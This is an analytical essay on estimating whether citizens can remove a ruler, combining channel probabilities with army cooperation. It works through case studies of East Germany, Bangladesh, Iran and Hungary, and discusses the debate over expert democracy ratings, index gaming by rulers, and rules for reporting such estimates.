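Take an invented country, Meridia, where a clear majority wants the president gone. Suppose that in any year protest has a 10% chance of removing him, elections and strikes 5%, defection 5%, and leaks and official refusal 2%. The average is 5.5% and the weakest channel is 2%. But Meridians need only one channel to work. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one does is

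$$1-(0.90\times0.95\times0.95\times0.98)\approx 20\%$$

| Yearly chances | Average | Weakest channel | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 5%, 2% | 5.5% | 2% | 20% |
| Protest falls to 2% | 3.5% | 2% | 13% |
| Leaks and refusal fall to 0% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| All four halve | 2.75% | 1% | 11% |

The four channels are alternative ways to remove a ruler, so it makes little sense to judge a country by its weakest one. In the table, this rule completely misses the collapse of protest and treats the loss of the least useful channel as the end of removal capacity.

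The average does better, ranking the four rows in the same order as the chance that at least one channel works. This is because that chance is close to the sum of the channels' individual chances when each is small. The average is a poor guide when one channel is strong. Suppose voters in one country have an 80% chance of removing a ruler and there is no other channel, while another country has four channels at 20% each. Both countries average 20%, but the chance of a removal is 80% in the first and 59% in the second.

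Small differences in the yearly chance of removal also add up. With a 20% chance of being removed each year, Meridia's president has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 years. If the chance of removal through every channel halves, the chance of lasting 20 years rises to 11%.

### When every channel needs the army

The 20% assumes that the channels are independent, and in many countries they aren't. A crowd needs soldiers not to shoot. An election winner needs them to let the loser's term end, and a mutinous battalion needs the rest of the army to stay in barracks. If *a* is the chance that the army stands aside, and *c* is a channel's chance of success when it does, the yearly chance of a removal is

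$$P=a\left[1-\prod_i(1-c_i)\right]$$

Suppose Meridia's army has a 25% chance of standing aside and, if it does, the four channels have chances of 40%, 20%, 20% and 8% of succeeding. Their individual overall chances are still 10%, 5%, 5% and 2%. But the combined chance is now 16% a year rather than 20%, and it can't exceed 25% however well Meridians organise.

The difference can be much larger over 20 years. If the generals decide afresh each year, the president has about a 3% chance of lasting that long. If they are either loyal throughout or disloyal throughout, he has a 75% chance. The same four channel scores are therefore compatible with both a 1% and a 75% chance of a twenty-year presidency. If an automated guard cut from 25% to 5% the chance that the president's forces stand aside, his 75% chance of lasting 20 years would rise to 95%.

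Researchers who measure democracy also have to choose between multiplying components and averaging them. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) repeats the standard advice to multiply when a high score requires every component. V-Dem's electoral democracy index takes the average of a multiplicative version and an additive one. For removal capacity, it seems better to multiply by whatever all the channels need and to treat the rest as alternatives. A channel that doesn't need the army, such as a party replacing its own leader, belongs outside the multiplication.

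### Four cases, with the outcome covered up

Each case below uses only evidence from before a cut-off date. The test is rough because the preventive repression index covers none of the four dates, and nobody had counted required cooperators in any of the four countries.

**East Germany, end of August 1989.** The secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Outsiders didn't know these numbers, but they knew that surveillance was extensive. Voters couldn't remove the government through elections. In May it had reported almost 99% support for its candidates, although church and opposition groups had watched some of the counts and found more "no" votes than it announced. Soviet tanks had crushed the last mass uprising, in 1953.

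Most of this pointed to a very low removal capacity, but the regime could no longer count on the Soviet tanks that had saved it in 1953. In July, Mikhail Gorbachev had ruled out the use of force between allied states. On October 9, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. The party dropped its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9.

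An assessor who judged East Germany in 1989 by its surveillance would have been badly wrong. Asking which forces the regime needed to stay in power would have revealed a change, but not that the regime would fall within months. It still had its own armed police, and its leaders had publicly approved of the killings in Beijing that June. The police held their fire, which is why Gorbachev's speech looks decisive in hindsight.

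**Bangladesh, end of June 2024.** Sheikh Hasina had governed since 2009, and the main opposition party had boycotted the January election after the police arrested thousands of its members. Her government had often restricted the internet. But large protests still took place, and students had won concessions from her in 2018.

The evidence on the army conflicted. The army earned money and prestige from United Nations peacekeeping, which it could lose by shooting civilians, and it recruited from the general population rather than from a favoured minority. But the new army chief was related to Hasina by marriage, and the army had a long record of coups and political intervention. Armies with such a record seem less likely to desert a ruler during an uprising.

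In July the government met student protests with gunfire, an internet shutdown and a curfew. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died. On August 4 the army's commanders decided that their troops would not fire on crowds to enforce the curfew, and Hasina fled to India the next day. An assessor using the indicators would have correctly focused on the army but could not have told from them what it would do. Peacekeeping income could explain the army's decision in hindsight, but the general's family tie to Hasina would have explained the opposite decision equally well.

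As of December 27, 2025, Iran's government had cameras that could identify people in the street and had shown that it could cut off the internet. The Revolutionary Guards and their militia, the Basij, were separate from the regular army and chose their members for loyalty. Security forces had shot protesters in 2019 and 2022, and no large unit had changed sides. These facts suggested that big protests would be hard to organise and that the Guards would obey orders if they happened.

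Protests began in Tehran's bazaar the next day. They had reached all 31 provinces and about 190 cities before the government cut the internet, according to Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*. So the cameras did not prevent a mass protest. The guards did obey, and the regime survived by killing people on a scale that is still in dispute:

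- The government announced 3,117 deaths on January 21, a figure that officials say includes security personnel.
- By then Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, had documented at least 3,428 killings and thought the real number was much higher.
- HRANA, a US-based group that verifies individual cases, had confirmed 5,459 deaths by January 24 and was investigating more than 17,000 others, The Jerusalem Post reported. A wiki page, *2026 Iran massacres*, gives its verified total in February as 7,007.
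- Salari (2026), in *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, describes estimates of more than 30,000.
- The exile broadcaster Iran International put the toll at more than 36,500, citing classified documents, field reports and witnesses.

The figures measure different things. *Deeply Conflicting Casualty Figures Continue to Shape the Narrative*, by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC, distinguishes HRANA's verified cases from some higher totals that seem to be loose estimates. Verified counts are likely to miss deaths, particularly during an internet blackout, so about 7,000 is a better minimum than the official 3,117, and the maximum is unknown. In September a UN mission found that security forces had killed "on a massive scale in all provinces" and concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran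 focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

Even by the government's own figure, its forces killed thousands of people without defecting, so the verdict on defection doesn't depend on which total is right. Iran has since been at war with the United States, so whatever happens to its rulers now will be weak evidence of whether Iranians alone could have removed them.

**Hungary, March 27, 2026.** Two weeks before the election, ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026) described the obstacles facing the opposition. ODIHR is the election-monitoring office of the OSCE, an organisation of European, Central Asian and North American states. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had controlled parliament for 16 years. Parliament had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies and abolished the limit on campaign spending. Pro-government media were much larger than independent media. But most people the observers interviewed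 trusted the voter register and the technical competence of election officials, and parties with national lists could send observers to polling stations.

Independent pollsters had the opposition party, Tisza, clearly ahead, but pollsters close to the government predicted a Fidesz win. If the assessor trusted the independent polls, the remaining doubt was whether Orbán would accept defeat.

Tisza won 53% of the list vote to Fidesz's 39%, and 141 of the 199 seats. Orbán congratulated Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, on election night, earlier than expected, according to Michigan Public (2026). ODIHR's observers found no level playing field and saw generative AI used to discredit opponents, but they judged the race competitive.

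The indicators did well here, though the one for the electoral system needed careful interpretation. Rules that magnify the largest party's win protect an incumbent only while the incumbent's party is the largest. In 2022 the system gave Fidesz 135 seats for 54% of the vote, so critics reasonably saw it as an obstacle to the opposition. In 2026 it gave Tisza even more seats for a slightly smaller share.

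### What Hungary's new majority did next

Tisza had enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served, which bars Orbán from returning. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) calls the limit retroactive. In July parliament set age limits for constitutional judges and capped how long its own members can serve, as n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reported. On July 19 President Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous parliament had elected, signed an amendment that ended his own term (Badanjak, *Predsjednik potpisao vlastitu smjenu, odlazi točno u ponoć, Orban u šoku*, 2026).

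OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) describes Magyar's aim as dismantling Orbán's system and restoring the rule of law. Hanson's *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (2026) reports that many Hungarians support this, but analysts warn of a backlash.

The effect on removal capacity is mixed. An eight-year limit will also bind Magyar, unless his majority changes it. But rulers leave office more readily when they expect to be safe afterward, and a future prime minister who remembers a retroactive ban may expect worse treatment after a defeat. An assessor should now apply the same indicators to Magyar's government as to Orbán's.

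### Hits, misses and hindsight

| Case | What the evidence pointed to | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany 1989 | No mass protest; Soviet help in doubt | Mass protest; police held fire; regime fell | Miss on protest, partial hit on force |
| Bangladesh 2024 | Protest possible; army's choice unclear | Army refused to fire; ruler fled | Right question, no forecast |
| Iran 2025–26 | Large protests unlikely; guards would shoot | Vast protests; guards shot; regime survived | Miss on protest, hit on defection |
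| Hungary 2026 | Unfair campaign, credible count, challenger ahead | Landslide; incumbent conceded | Hit on the vote, concession uncertain |

Surveillance was the worst predictor. It predicted little protest in East Germany and Iran, but both had enormous crowds. In the three cases where the outcome depended on protest, the conduct of the armed forces distinguished the rulers who fell from the one who survived.

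The four cases do not show that surveillance is unimportant. All four are famous because a crowd or a strong challenger appeared, so a country where surveillance stopped the first hundred protesters would not be on the list. Three of the four also ended with the ruler's removal, whereas fewer than one autocracy in twenty collapses in a typical year.

A fair test would draw countries and years at random, including quiet ones, and give coders only documents from before each cut-off date. Suppose it covered 1,000 country-years, and 38 ended in collapse. A forecaster who said 3.8% every time would have an average squared error (a Brier score) of 0.0366. Suppose also that the indicators flagged 100 of the country-years, and half of the collapses fell among them. Forecasts of 19% for the flagged country-years and 2.1% for the rest would score 0.0340, only 7% better. It can therefore take hundreds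 of cases to show that even a quite useful indicator works. This test would still measure the chance of a removal rather than removal capacity, unless the coders could also establish where most people wanted the ruler gone.

Hiding the outcome from coders is hard too. Anyone who knows much about East Germany knows that its rulers lost power in 1989, and any language model trained on history has that outcome in its training data. The cleanest evidence will come from forecasts that assessors publish now and score once the outcomes are known.

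### The dispute over expert ratings

Several of the indicators depend on expert ratings, and political scientists disagree about whether experts have become too pessimistic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) used facts that need little judgement to look for a worldwide decline in democracy. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in prison, but fewer were dying for their work. Little and Meng's equally weighted index of twelve such measures generally kept rising slowly after 2000, while V-Dem's and Freedom House's scores fell modestly.

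They suggest that alarming news coverage may have made experts harsher, or that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that simple facts don't capture. They think harsher experts account for at least part of the gap. Their best argument is that rulers control the media and ban rivals in order to win, so if these methods were working better, incumbents should be winning more.

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen in nearly every country and on nearly every question. Instead, between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Ratings of free expression fell far more often than ratings of vote buying. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had revised their earlier scores on any of the relevant variables, and those revisions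 did not tend to be more pessimistic. They also criticised the rival index because it gives term limits the same weight as the right to vote and lacks at least a quarter of the data for 43% of country-years.

In a later experiment, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. A random half answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated that trend 0.04 lower than the other half did, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also 0.08 more negative about their country's restaurants, a statistically significant difference.

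Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep world trends out of their ratings of democracy, but that may be too generous. The margin of error on the democracy question allows an effect as large as 0.11, which is bigger than the effect on the restaurant question. Also, asking about world trends only reminds experts of a belief they already hold, so the experiment can't show how they would rate their country without that belief.

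*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) used observable facts to predict the scores of three existing indices. It found a decline in democracy that started later and was milder than some of those indices show. The Freedom House scores fitted recent facts worst.

The rate at which incumbents lose can't show on its own whether removal capacity has changed, because it could hold steady while removal capacity fell if more incumbents had become unpopular. Assessors should use ratings of specific practices, such as censorship, with their margins of error, and look for an observable fact that moved in the same direction. If none did, they should report the disagreement instead of hiding it in an average.

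### How rulers could game the indicators

Once an index is public, a ruler can improve the score without giving up any power. One harmless march a month, announced in advance, would give Sudria the best possible score on the preventive repression index. A president could also keep one well-known leaker in a meaningless job.

Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a test for election fraud. Researchers check the second digits of official counts because people who invent results tend to favour certain digits, but officials who have read the research can evade the test by randomising them. The same rule can also mean different things in different places. Rafael Correa abolished term limits in Ecuador to stay in office, while Turkey adopted them as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan concentrated power, so an index that rewards term limits would have raised Turkey's score.

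To make the score harder to game, an assessor can publish the method but wait until the year has ended to choose at random which cities, trials and contracts to examine. The assessor can also compare indicators that should move together. If announced marches multiply but none concerns the president, the ruler has probably found an easy way to raise the score. Some gaming is still welcome, because a ruler who gives rival parties signed copies of every local vote count makes fraud harder even if the aim is to impress foreign investors.

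### When publishing the verdict changes it

A report that Sudrians can no longer remove their president might help make that true. University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, an account of Anastasopoulos and Lian's research, uses the term "panopticon bluff" for the advantage rulers gain when people wrongly believe that surveillance covers everything. An independent verdict that resistance is hopeless would support the bluff. If a protest depends on a few people going first, such a verdict might be enough to keep them at home.

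An encouraging verdict can also do harm, because people who march because of it may face guards like Iran's. Neither danger justifies distorting the estimate, since readers would soon learn to discount it. But the assessor can give evidence that surveillance fails as much prominence as evidence that it works, and can say plainly that the estimate does not predict the outcome of any particular march.

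Some details should stay private. The count of required cooperators may show that three engineers or one brigade could stop a crackdown, and a ruler who read this would know whom to replace. The public version can give the size of the group without identifying it, provided a second team checks the full version.

### Rules for reporting

A report on Sudria might read as follows.

> If a clear majority of Sudrians wants the president gone, the chance that they could remove him within five years is between 5% and 59%. Our confidence is low, because we have no good evidence on whether the presidential guard would fire on a crowd.

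The range comes from the formula for channels that all need the army. The low end assumes a 5% chance that the guard stands aside, a 40% yearly chance that some channel then works, and a guard whose loyalty never changes. The high end assumes 25% and 65% for those chances, and a guard that decides afresh each year. A single figure of 30% would hide that one unknown accounts for most of the spread.

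The example follows four rules:

- State the condition and the period. "Sudria scores 0.3" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what happens at 0.3.
- Give a range wide enough to cover rival assumptions about how the channels depend on one another, as well as errors in the data.
- Report confidence separately from probability. A 5% estimate that rests on court records and footage deserves more trust than one that rests on two exiles' recollections.
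- Call removal capacity "shrinking" only if it fell under every plausible assumption, and "gone" only if even the top of the range is close to zero.

The report should also list in advance what would change the verdict. For Sudria, the estimate should rise if guards refused an order or the president began to rotate their commanders every few months, which would suggest that he doubted them. It should fall if the guard cleared a large hostile crowd with a few dozen hand-picked operators. If an event on the list happens and the estimate doesn't change, the assessor should explain why. Old verdicts should stay online with their dates, so that anyone can check how often events happened when assessors gave them a 20% chance.
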